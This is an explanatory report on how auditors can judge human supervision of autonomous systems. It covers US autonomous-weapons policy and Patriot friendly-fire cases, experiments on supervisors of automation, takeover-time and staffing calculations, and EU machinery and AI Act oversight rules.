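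Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

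Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Patriot's defence of a base against missiles appears to fit this exemption, although the system killed three people whom nobody meant to target. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

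The exemption does not cover testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through realistic trials against opponents who adapt, and later software changes need further tests. The Pentagon's test director can order a new trial of the whole system if its transitions between operating states have changed. The Army's use of standby in 2003 made one of those transitions far more dangerous through a change in procedure rather than software. The directive also lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction as possible causes of a weapon's failure. An investigator who applied it to the F/A-18 case could not clear the weapon just because the software had followed its rules.

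### One function or one grade

Suppose an army has two weapons. One is a drone that flies for ten hours without help, finds vehicles and ranks them, but fires only at the vehicle an operator picks. The other is a gun on a post that fires at anybody who crosses a line. On a scale of high, medium and low, most people would probably rate the drone's autonomy high and the gun's low. The Foundation for American Innovation's planning test would also rate the gun low-autonomy at most, because engineers wrote its one sequence of actions in advance. The directive classes the gun as autonomous and requires senior review for it, but classes the drone as semi-autonomous and exempts it from that review.

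The directive gives the more useful answer because it classifies weapons by the decision that can kill somebody, regardless of the machine's other abilities. An auditor of civilian robots could do the same by finding the one or two decisions that could injure a person and recording who makes them. For the hospital delivery robot, the important decision is what goes into the cabinet, and staff make it.

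The definition of an operator-supervised weapon also has the advantage of setting a time limit, since the operator must be able to intervene before the weapon does unacceptable damage. If trials showed that crews could not stop a Patriot launch in time, the Army would have difficulty claiming the exemption for supervised weapons. However, the definition covers weapons "designed" to allow this intervention, so a manufacturer might argue that its intention was enough. J3016 has a similar weakness, since the level depends on the carmaker's intention.

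### Where selecting ends

The directive defines selection as identifying a target for engagement. It also lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator makes the final choice. If the screen shows one target, labels it hostile and leaves a minute to decide, the operator who presses the button has formally selected it. But the computer has done nearly all the identifying, as it did for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

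Homing missiles can also be hard to classify. Some search for a target only after launch, and the directive treats these as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make the missile likely to detect only the chosen target. The same missile might therefore qualify over open sea but be a doubtful case in a crowded harbour. In the F/A-18 case, Hawley believes that the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, searched for a nonexistent ballistic missile, and found the aircraft. If so, neither the crew nor the computer on the ground had selected the F/A-18.

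Experts still disagree over what the directive should cover. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a new one that treats the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon. This would cover software that recommends targets to people, which the current test can leave out because a person still makes the final choice.

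### "Appropriate" judgment or "meaningful" control

The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) and the Arms Control Association both criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguous phrase from *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). Breaking Defense found that the 2023 edition added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. An auditor can check whether the senior officials signed, but has no threshold for how much judgment they should have required.

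The US government has defended the word "appropriate" in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that no fixed amount of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. Patriot's record supports this argument. After Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force required its own specific approval for every launch. According to Hawley, ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, but the nine that Patriot had already engaged had caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. Requiring a person to approve every shot from every weapon would let some missiles through, although it would also prevent some mistakes.

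Many campaigners and some governments want a stricter standard, which they call meaningful human control. It has no agreed definition either, but its supporters usually mean that the person must understand the weapon, know enough about the situation, and have the time and authority to refuse. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines the standard through air defence, including the Patriot system and the shooting down of three airliners.

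The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to refuse. They had a minute to do so, little preparation for false alarms and poor information about the airspace. They would probably fail the stricter standard, but they might pass a loose reading of "appropriate" because trained people made the decision under approved rules.

The main reason to want something stricter is the US experience with an earlier flexible phrase, "positive human control". Hawley reports that US air defence operated under this requirement for about 20 years, though nobody had clearly defined it. Officials said they met it even when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

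Flexible wording is defensible if each weapon gets its own measurable threshold. For Patriot, an auditor could mix false tracks with real ones in an exercise, without warning the crew, and record how many false tracks they refuse to engage and how long each decision takes. The acceptable results could differ between a massed missile attack and a quiet night with hundreds of friendly aircraft in the air. Such tests would probably still find problems. Hawley wrote in 2017 that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in trials of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

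### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. An auditor should therefore cite the directive's edition as well as the weapon's class. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets deadlines for the work.

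The order followed a dispute over who may limit the use of AI in weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

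A week after the order, US Senator Gallego warned Hegseth that a hurried revision could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would offset any cut in testing or in commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His office says his questions included friendly fire.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine. In the revision, the Pentagon foresees AI starting actions while people monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". To check that, an auditor would need the Pentagon's list of critical decisions and how long a person has to refuse each one.

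## Experiments on people who supervise automation

How well an override works depends on the person who has to use it. The Patriot crew had a minute to refuse a launch and still fired at a friendly aircraft. Since the 1970s, psychologists have had people supervise automation in simulators and then made the automation fail. Most of the participants were students, which limits what an auditor can conclude about trained staff.

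### Automation at four stages

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) rates each of the four stages of automation separately. Hospital equipment, for example, can alert staff to abnormal symptoms (gathering information), combine the symptoms into a diagnosis (analysing it), recommend a treatment (choosing an action) and deliver a drug through a pump (carrying it out). A doctor may still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis. In this model, the ten levels that began with Sheridan and Verplank describe only the third stage, choosing an action.

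The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate. They should first consider the effects on people, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor with poor situation awareness may see the robot stop and not know why.

### Endsley and Kiris's navigation task

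Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how much people lose track of a situation when software makes the decisions. Their participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice or makes decisions in a narrow field. Gawron (2019) describes the experiment's five conditions in *Automation in Aviation*.

| Condition | What the software did | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
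| Manual | Nothing | Decided and acted |
| Decision support | Suggested a decision | Decided and acted |
| Consensual AI | Decided, and acted if the person agreed | Agreed or refused |
| Monitored AI | Decided and acted unless the person objected | Could veto |
| Full automation | Decided and acted | Nothing |

The expert system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the poor awareness was most likely caused by a change from active to passive processing of information. People who watch a program work out a route don't need to understand the situation as well as people who work it out themselves.

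Gawron reproduces a chart in which the percentage of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. The chart has no exact values, and Gawron does not say whether the responses were navigation decisions or answers to questions about the situation.

A later meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies, summarised the experiment using Kendall's tau, a measure that compares every pair of conditions. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition did better in every pair and −1 if it did worse in every pair. For recovery after the failure, tau was −0.84. Five conditions form ten pairs, and tau is −0.84 when seven pairs favour less automation and three are ties (−7/√(10 × 7)). Three of the five conditions were therefore statistically indistinguishable. If the chart shows the same pattern, these were the middle three, so whether people received advice,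 gave approval or held a veto made no detectable difference.

Tau was also −0.84 for situation awareness but 0 for workload. Participants became less aware of the situation without finding the work any easier, so an auditor who only asks supervisors whether they are overloaded could miss the problem.

### Eighteen experiments combined

In 2014, Onnasch and three colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and averaged the resulting rank correlations (Kendall's tau).

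| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Recovery after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The workload result is the weakest of the four, with a test statistic of −1.284 that falls short of the critical value of −1.363 in the paper's table. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments and showed little or no such effect in the others.

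One of the 18 experiments used a robot, a simulated arm that Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control. Its results fitted the pattern. With more automation, routine performance improved, workload fell and situation awareness declined, all with a tau of 1 or −1. In Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), however, more automation came with better awareness (+0.60) and higher workload (+0.80), the opposite of the pattern on both measures.

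The meta-analysis does not measure the size of these effects, because it uses only rankings. A tau of −0.34 could stand for a delay of half a second or half a minute. Onnasch and colleagues also could not have ranked some systems. Suppose one warehouse robot identifies spills by itself but leaves the response to a guard. Another only flags possible spills for the guard to check, but then suggests whether to close the aisle. The first has more automation in the analysing stage and the second has more in the choosing stage, so nobody can say which has more overall without a common unit for the two stages. Onnasch and colleagues doubt that one can exist.

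The best-known finding of the meta-analysis by Onnasch, Manzey and their colleagues is that automation's drawbacks increase sharply when it moves from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and are better prepared to take over. The −0.90 has a weak basis, though, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, according to the meta-analysis's table, and Onnasch and Manzey helped to write up both.

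Another experiment gives the idea some independent support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. An auditor could therefore look especially closely at a software update that makes a robot choose actions it previously only suggested.

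Onnasch and colleagues also found that each increase in automation seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk, with no safe point in the middle of their data. They therefore reject the common advice that medium automation is best. A "medium" grade is no reason to expect a supervisor to recover well.

### What supervisors miss

People can overlook a fault even when their instruments show it. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which a computer aid sometimes failed to mention an event that the instruments clearly showed. Participants with the aid missed about 41 percent of these events, while those with only the instruments missed 3 percent. Participants did even worse when the aid gave wrong advice.

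A hospital could have the same problem with an app that alerts staff when a delivery robot gets stuck. The app would help while it worked, but staff might stop checking the corridor. An auditor could switch off the alerts without telling the ward, leave the robot stuck behind a bed, and time how long it takes someone to notice.

Trained professionals also let their minds wander. Gawron describes a simulator study in which 18 airline pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21 percent of the time when the flight went to plan and 7 percent when it did not. In a separate study, 16 airline pilots kept their skill at scanning instruments and flying by hand despite using automation, but not their cognitive skills. Someone who supervises a robot might likewise still be good with a joystick but slow to work out where the robot is or what it is about to do.

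Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, calls the underlying problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less able people are to take over from it. A supervisor who has watched 5,000 faultless deliveries has had little reason to stay alert and no practice dealing with faults. Slides hosted by NASA suggest that more transparent automation can reduce the consequences of failures by helping people stay aware of the situation. Onnasch and colleagues found no such benefit from clearer displays, but they had too few experiments to rule one out.

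The evidence on drivers who supervise their cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about whether the workload was much like that of manual driving. Some of those studies had also found that drivers looked away from the road far more often.

Intervening can also be dangerous for the supervisor. In Swedish data on accidents with automated machines, which Gawron summarises, about a quarter happened while somebody was correcting a fault, such as releasing stuck material. In an analysis of robot accidents, the share was 60 percent. Case studies found that operators hurried to keep production going and corrected faults themselves instead of waiting for somebody better qualified. An auditor should therefore watch how staff free a stuck robot and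 check that it cannot start moving while they do.

### When a hazard leaves three seconds

Takeover time runs from when a hazard becomes visible or an alarm sounds until the supervisor has responded effectively. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. How long this takes depends on the task, so a figure from a driving simulator may be quite wrong for a hospital robot. It also matters whether a request to take over is mandatory, because a driver can safely ignore an optional request but missing a mandatory one can cause a crash.

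Suppose a hospital delivery robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, and its remote supervisor can first see a person on the floor when the robot is 3.6 metres away. The supervisor has 3 seconds to stop the robot before it reaches the person. An auditor stages this hazard 20 times with the hospital's own supervisors, without warning them, and includes the robot's stopping time in their takeover time.

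| Takeover time | Trials | Share that would be in time if the hazard left this long |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 seconds | 2 | 10 percent within 3 seconds |
| Over 3 and up to 6 seconds | 8 | 50 percent within 6 seconds |
| Over 6 and up to 10 seconds | 7 | 85 percent within 10 seconds |
| Over 10 seconds, or no response | 3 | Not applicable |

Half of the trials took more than 6 seconds, and only two were fast enough, so the override does not count as a safeguard against this hazard, even though the stop button works and somebody is always on duty. The robot has to detect the person and stop by itself.

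The hospital could also slow the robot down. At 0.6 metres per second, the supervisor would have 6 seconds, which would still be too little in half of the trials. At 0.36 metres per second, the supervisor would have 10 seconds, which would be too little in 15 percent of the trials. The same override might be adequate for a robot that is slowly running out of battery, so the auditor should judge it separately for each hazard.

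An average response time can hide how often supervisors respond too late. If one supervisor always needed 2 seconds and another always needed 10, their average would be 6, but only the first would stop the robot in time. Real hazards also leave very different amounts of time, as the Autopilot crashes showed.

### How many robots one person can supervise

A company's report that one person supervises ten robots means little unless we also know how often the robots need help and for how long. Suppose a delivery robot works alone for 20 minutes on average and then needs 2 minutes of a supervisor's time. While the supervisor helps one robot, ten others can be working, so one person can supervise at most 20/2 + 1 = 11 robots.

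That limit assumes that the robots take turns, which they won't. The table uses a standard queueing model with the same averages, in which requests come at random, some take longer than others, and the supervisor helps one robot at a time.

| Robots per supervisor | Time the supervisor is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 percent | 18 percent | 24 seconds |
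| 6 | 52 percent | 44 percent | 1.3 minutes |
| 11 | 84 percent | 79 percent | 4.3 minutes |

With 11 robots, the supervisor is free for a sixth of the time, yet most requests have to wait. A 4-minute wait may be acceptable for a trolley of linen but not for a robot blocking a fire exit. Even with three robots, almost one request in five would arrive while the supervisor was busy, and the average wait would be too long for a hazard that left 3 seconds to respond.

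The model also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to understand each problem after the call begins. A supervisor who turns from one robot to another has to work out where the second robot is and what it was doing, which adds to the 2 minutes.

Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty in early 2026. Those assistants only advise the cars, so a hospital whose supervisors must also prevent collisions could not use that ratio as a benchmark. The auditor should ask about waiting times and also how many robots one person has to watch for problems the robots don't report.

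### The 2018 dispute over levels

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue in 2018 to whether levels of automation can predict how people will perform. David Kaber, an engineer who had run several of the experiments, wrote the lead article. He accepted that individual experiments had given inconsistent results and called for more detailed models, but argued for keeping levels in the meantime because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer designers.

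Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They had spent years testing operators in realistic simulators, and *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) lists studies going back to 1997. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used people other than students. In those four, tau for routine performance was −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which shows no pattern.

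This is a serious objection to the meta-analysis, but it doesn't show that professionals recover well from failures. Only one of the four experiments measured recovery. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect of automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence on whether levels are useful in practice is more persuasive. They quote a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration on airlines that had trained pilots with a fixed hierarchy of levels. Several of the airlines abandoned it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit a single hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody had found levels useful, and nobody said yes. An auditor describing a robot with several independent functions has the same difficulty as the airlines.

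Other contributors took positions in between. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the four-stage model he had helped create and argued that simplifying some parts and elaborating others would meet some of Kaber's concerns. John Lee, as quoted by EE World, thought that looking at a system from several perspectives might achieve more than refining the question of "who does what".

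Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full nuclear control room simulator. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they reported that situation awareness rose with more automation, when it was predicted to fall. They found none of the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five criticisms in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most damaging is that the automation, which guided the crews through procedures, never failed. The fault was in a valve in the plant. A more capable assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that is little evidence of how they would manage if the assistant itself broke down. Wickens and colleagues also objected that crews had to say in the awareness test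 which readings were important, when a crew in trouble needs to know what the readings are. The study did not measure routine performance, and the crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

The remaining criticism was that eight crews in each condition might be too few to detect a real effect. Audits have the same limitation. If all eight supervisors in a test stop the robot in time, a true failure rate of 31 percent is still plausible, because at that rate all eight would succeed about 5 percent of the time (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

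Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and researchers were still arguing about the nuclear study after 2024. Wickens and colleagues conceded that the original 18 experiments did not involve real operators in complex settings, and called it an open question whether the effect applies there.

The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that novices doing simple tasks recover worse when automation does more for them. The nuclear study is weak evidence that professionals differ. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that inferring from a robot's level how well its supervisors will perform requires evidence from trained people doing realistic work, and that there is very little of it.

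An auditor can avoid the problem by testing the supervisors, using each side's criticisms to design the test. The test should use the staff who will do the job, in the place where they will work, as Jamieson and Skraaning would insist. It should include a fault in the automation itself, as Wickens and colleagues would insist, such as a map that puts the robot in the wrong corridor. Halfway through, the auditor can pause the exercise and ask the supervisors where the robot is, what it is carrying and what it will do next.

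## The EU machinery rules on supervising and stopping robots

An alert, well-trained supervisor still needs equipment that shows what the robot is doing and can stop it. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers who sell robots in the EU to supply some of that equipment. It replaces a 2006 directive, and robots that reached the market under that directive before 20 January 2027 may stay on sale.

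Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the regulation never uses the word "robot". It covers machinery, which roughly means linked parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves. Most robots fit that description. The regulation covers warehouse robots, but its exclusions include weapons, cars and most household appliances, which rules out Patriot, Teslas and probably Roombas.

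The requirements mostly set goals and leave the details to standards bodies. For example, an emergency stop must be "quickly accessible", but the regulation gives no distance in metres. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has listed in its Official Journal, the authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

### Duties without grades

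The regulation uses the phrase "varying levels of autonomy" in its requirements on risk assessment, ergonomics and control systems, but it defines no levels. Mahler expects this to cause doubt about machines with very little autonomy. This should affect few of today's robots, because the phrase always appears with a second condition, that the machine has "self-evolving behaviour or logic".

The rules define autonomy only for mobile machinery, and the definition has no grades. A machine is autonomous mobile machinery if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work in its area "without permanent interaction of an operator". Mahler notes that this idea of autonomy is narrow because it concerns only safety functions. It would include the night-time warehouse fleet, which had low autonomy on the Foundation for American Innovation's scale, but exclude a robot that planned a whole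 day's work and relied on somebody walking beside it to brake.

The manufacturer's duties then depend on what the machine does.

| What the machine does | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Has hazardous moving parts | An emergency stop, with some exceptions |
| Travels without an operator | An enclosed zone, detection of people and obstacles, or both; where relevant, a supervisory function |
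| Changes its own behaviour | Limits on its tasks and movements, a record of safety decisions, and a way to correct it at any time |
| Performs a safety function with machine learning that evolves | An assessment of that function by an outside body |

One robot can appear in all four rows. Two auditors could agree on which duties apply to it even if they disagree about whether its autonomy is medium or high.

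### What the supervisor can see and do

The supervisory function is a device for "remote non permanent surveillance" of an autonomous machine, so the supervisor is not expected to watch a screen continuously. This fits another requirement, that manufacturers avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration. It is also sensible, because people in experiments monitored reliable automation poorly.

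Because the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, the manufacturer must make the machine alert them to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or impending, that needs intervention. While the supervisory function is active, the supervisor must also have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement in its area.

The supervisor can only order the machine to stop, to start, or to move to a safe position and a safe state. Supervising does not include steering the machine or approving its individual actions. Anyone who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver, and stricter rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or no confirming signal arrives within a set time.

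The regulation also requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions even when a supervisor sends an order, so a robot told to start while somebody is kneeling in front of it should stay still. But nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given the command to stop.

One sentence in the rules requires the manufacturer to make the supervisor's orders available only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are working. This is a good rule for starting the robot, but read literally, it also applies to stopping. A broken camera would then disable the remote stop just when the supervisor most needed it, which conflicts with the general requirement that nothing impede stopping. A manufacturer can avoid the conflict by making the robot stop by itself when the supervisor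 loses the view.

Under the last requirement, which looks the strictest, the machine must be unable to operate if the supervisory function is inactive. The function is a device, so a tablet left logged in on an empty desk may well count as active. Mahler criticises the regulation for not specifying when human supervision is required or how to organise it. The regulation does not set a number of robots per supervisor, a response time or qualifications for supervisors. It requires the device only "where relevant", and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it is.

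The criticism is accurate, but the gap exists partly because the regulation governs the design and sale of machines, and a manufacturer cannot decide who works nights in a customer's warehouse. National governments may add rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as these don't require changes to a machine that conflict with the regulation. A staffing requirement would fit better in those national rules. Mahler expects other laws, technical standards and the manufacturer's instructions to supply the missing detail.

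### Emergency stops

A machine must have at least one emergency stop device, unless the device would not reduce the risk or the machine is hand-held or hand-guided. The device must be clearly visible and quick to reach, and it must work in every operating mode. Once somebody presses it, the stop command must last until the device is deliberately released. Releasing the device may permit a restart but must not cause one.

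The emergency stop device must stop the hazard as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", which matters for robots that fall over when they lose power. It must also back up other protection, not replace it, so a manufacturer cannot leave out the sensors that detect people just because the robot has an emergency stop.

The section on stopping, which contains the emergency stop rules, does not apply to the "travelling function" of mobile machines. If a warehouse robot drives under a shelf and lifts it, those rules therefore cover the lift but apparently not the wheels. Separate rules require the machine to brake safely at every permitted load, speed and gradient, and require that a driver be able to stop it. An autonomous robot has no driver, so it is unclear whether a worker on the floor must have a button that stops the wheels. Many manufacturers will fit one anyway, but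 it needs testing while the robot is moving.

### Robots that change their own behaviour

If a robot's behaviour changes after it leaves the factory, the manufacturer's original tests may no longer describe it. The regulation therefore requires the robot's control system to keep it within a defined task and movement space. For example, a warehouse robot could learn faster routes between the shelves but could not start using a loading bay outside that space. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the robot is learning.

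Mahler doubts that manufacturers can always set these limits in advance. Customers usually decide what a robot does and where, and they change their minds. A software update or a new arm may also require wider limits. If a warehouse manager redraws the robot's map to include the loading bay, the robot can enter the bay without leaving its defined movement space, even though the manufacturer may never have assessed the risks there. Mahler leaves this problem to future standards.

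The manufacturer must enable the robot to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and this data must be kept for a year. A separate log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Both records are solely for proving compliance to an authority that makes a reasoned request. The regulation gives an insurer's auditor no right to these records, so the warehouse needs to secure access when it buys the robots.

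The regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct the machine to keep it safe, but does not specify who corrects it or how quickly. If a robot has learned to take corners too tightly, the supervisor can stop it within seconds, but the manufacturer might need a week to correct what it has learned.

### Who checks the manufacturer

For most robots, the manufacturer checks its own work, declares that the robot complies and attaches the CE mark, without having to involve anyone outside the company.

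A notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to carry out assessments, must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and such systems built into a machine. Manufacturers of separately sold sensors that detect people may assess the sensors themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they also need a notified body.

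Mahler names autonomous mobile machinery among the products for which notified bodies are crucial, but the regulation does not list it among the products that need one. A manufacturer could therefore sell 200 driverless warehouse robots on its own declaration, while a single safety scanner that keeps learning would need an outside assessment. The regulation also does not define "self-evolving". Many robots recognise people with a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze, and it is unclear whether such a network counts as self-evolving. It would need an outside assessment only if it does.

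The manufacturer must keep a technical file for at least 10 years. It contains the risk assessment, the test results and the instructions. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the file also describes, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it. Authorities can demand the source code of the safety software if they need it to check compliance. The file is the best starting point for any later audit, but customers have no general right to see it.

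In the most familiar kind of outside assessment, the notified body studies this file and tests a specimen. Its certificate lasts at most five years, during which the manufacturer must report changes that may affect compliance. The notified body can publish its evaluation report only if the manufacturer agrees. None of the procedures requires a visit to the customer's warehouse.

A customer, such as a warehouse, takes on the manufacturer's duties if it changes a robot in a way the manufacturer did not plan and the change creates a new hazard that calls for new guards or protective devices. This may apply to software changes as well as hardware changes.

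### Human oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals more directly with the human supervisor. Its human oversight requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives their current wording.

| | Supervisory function, Machinery Regulation | Article 14, AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | A view of the machine and alerts | The means to understand the system's abilities and limits and to interpret its output |
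| What the person can do | Stop it, start it or send it to a safe position | Disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop it in a safe state |
| How the law treats inattention | Manufacturers must avoid monitoring that needs lengthy concentration | The person must be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system |
| How many people must take part | Not specified | Not specified, except that some biometric identifications need two |

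Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system's level of autonomy can therefore affect how much oversight it needs, but the AI Act, like the Machinery Regulation, does not define these levels. A company might describe its robot's autonomy as low to justify weaker oversight. This is harder to do under the Machinery Regulation because its duties depend on what the machine does.

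Article 14 of the AI Act would have applied to few warehouse robots. AI in a product generally counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside assessment. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. This would usually exempt a program that finds shorter routes, but not a learning system that detects people.

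### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU exempted machinery from the direct application of most of these high-risk duties. The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) mentions the AI Act and aviation law but not machinery. By June 2026, when the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position, the title included the Machinery Regulation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the publication of the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect three days later, on 27 July.

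The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Its high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and the EU has to write requirements similar to the high-risk duties into each product law. The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B.

According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 14, and its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for AI in other products to the same date, so the machinery requirements should apply no later than those duties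 unless the Commission is late.

Supporters argue that one set of rules is easier to follow than two. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the complete machine. In 2024, Mahler found that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlapped. Both required human oversight and record-keeping, but the Machinery Regulation required manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, while the AI Act required logs of events for at least six months. Machine builders benefit somewhat from having only one record-keeping rule to read.

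The amendment also offers some support for the opposite case. One of its recitals, which explain a law's purpose, states that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". Companies could already combine the paperwork under the AI Act, and the amendment gives the Commission a new power to limit overlapping duties for products that remain in Section A. The EU could have reduced the duplication for machinery that way.

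The new requirements will concern health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. Mahler thought it tolerable that the Machinery Regulation does not address these rights, because the AI Act would cover them. The AI Act still does so for some uses of robots. For instance, software for migration control can be high-risk whether it runs on a robot or a laptop. The loss of protection is probably small, because the change affects the AI in a machine's safety systems, where the main danger is physical injury.

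The loss for supervision is more serious because the Commission need not carry over Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 26 is closer to a staffing rule than anything in the Machinery Regulation, and it would fit badly in a list of design requirements for manufacturers. The move therefore makes EU law less likely to fill the gap Mahler identified, though only for the small group of robots whose safety systems would have counted as high-risk.

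EUROGIP is right that the effect on robot design depends on what the Commission writes. Requiring manufacturers to show that supervisors understand the robot's limits would add a good deal to existing machinery law, while copying only the stop button from Article 14 would add almost nothing.

### Standards that have yet to arrive

In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation. Until some are, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. Those have also been delayed, which the Council's text gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

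The requirements apply whether or not a standard exists. Without one, each manufacturer has to argue for its own reading of phrases such as "complete and accurate view", and an auditor has to state which reading the audit uses.

### Checks on a warehouse robot

The night-time warehouse fleet, which nobody watches, is a good test of these rules. The auditor should first request the part of the risk assessment that explains whether a supervisory function is relevant. If the manufacturer decided it was not, the auditor should look for the reason, such as a locked zone that stops every robot when somebody opens the gate. If there is a supervisory function, the auditor can test it against each part of the requirement.

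| Requirement | Test | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor can see the working area | Compare the camera views with the floor plan | Aisles out of view and the delay in the picture |
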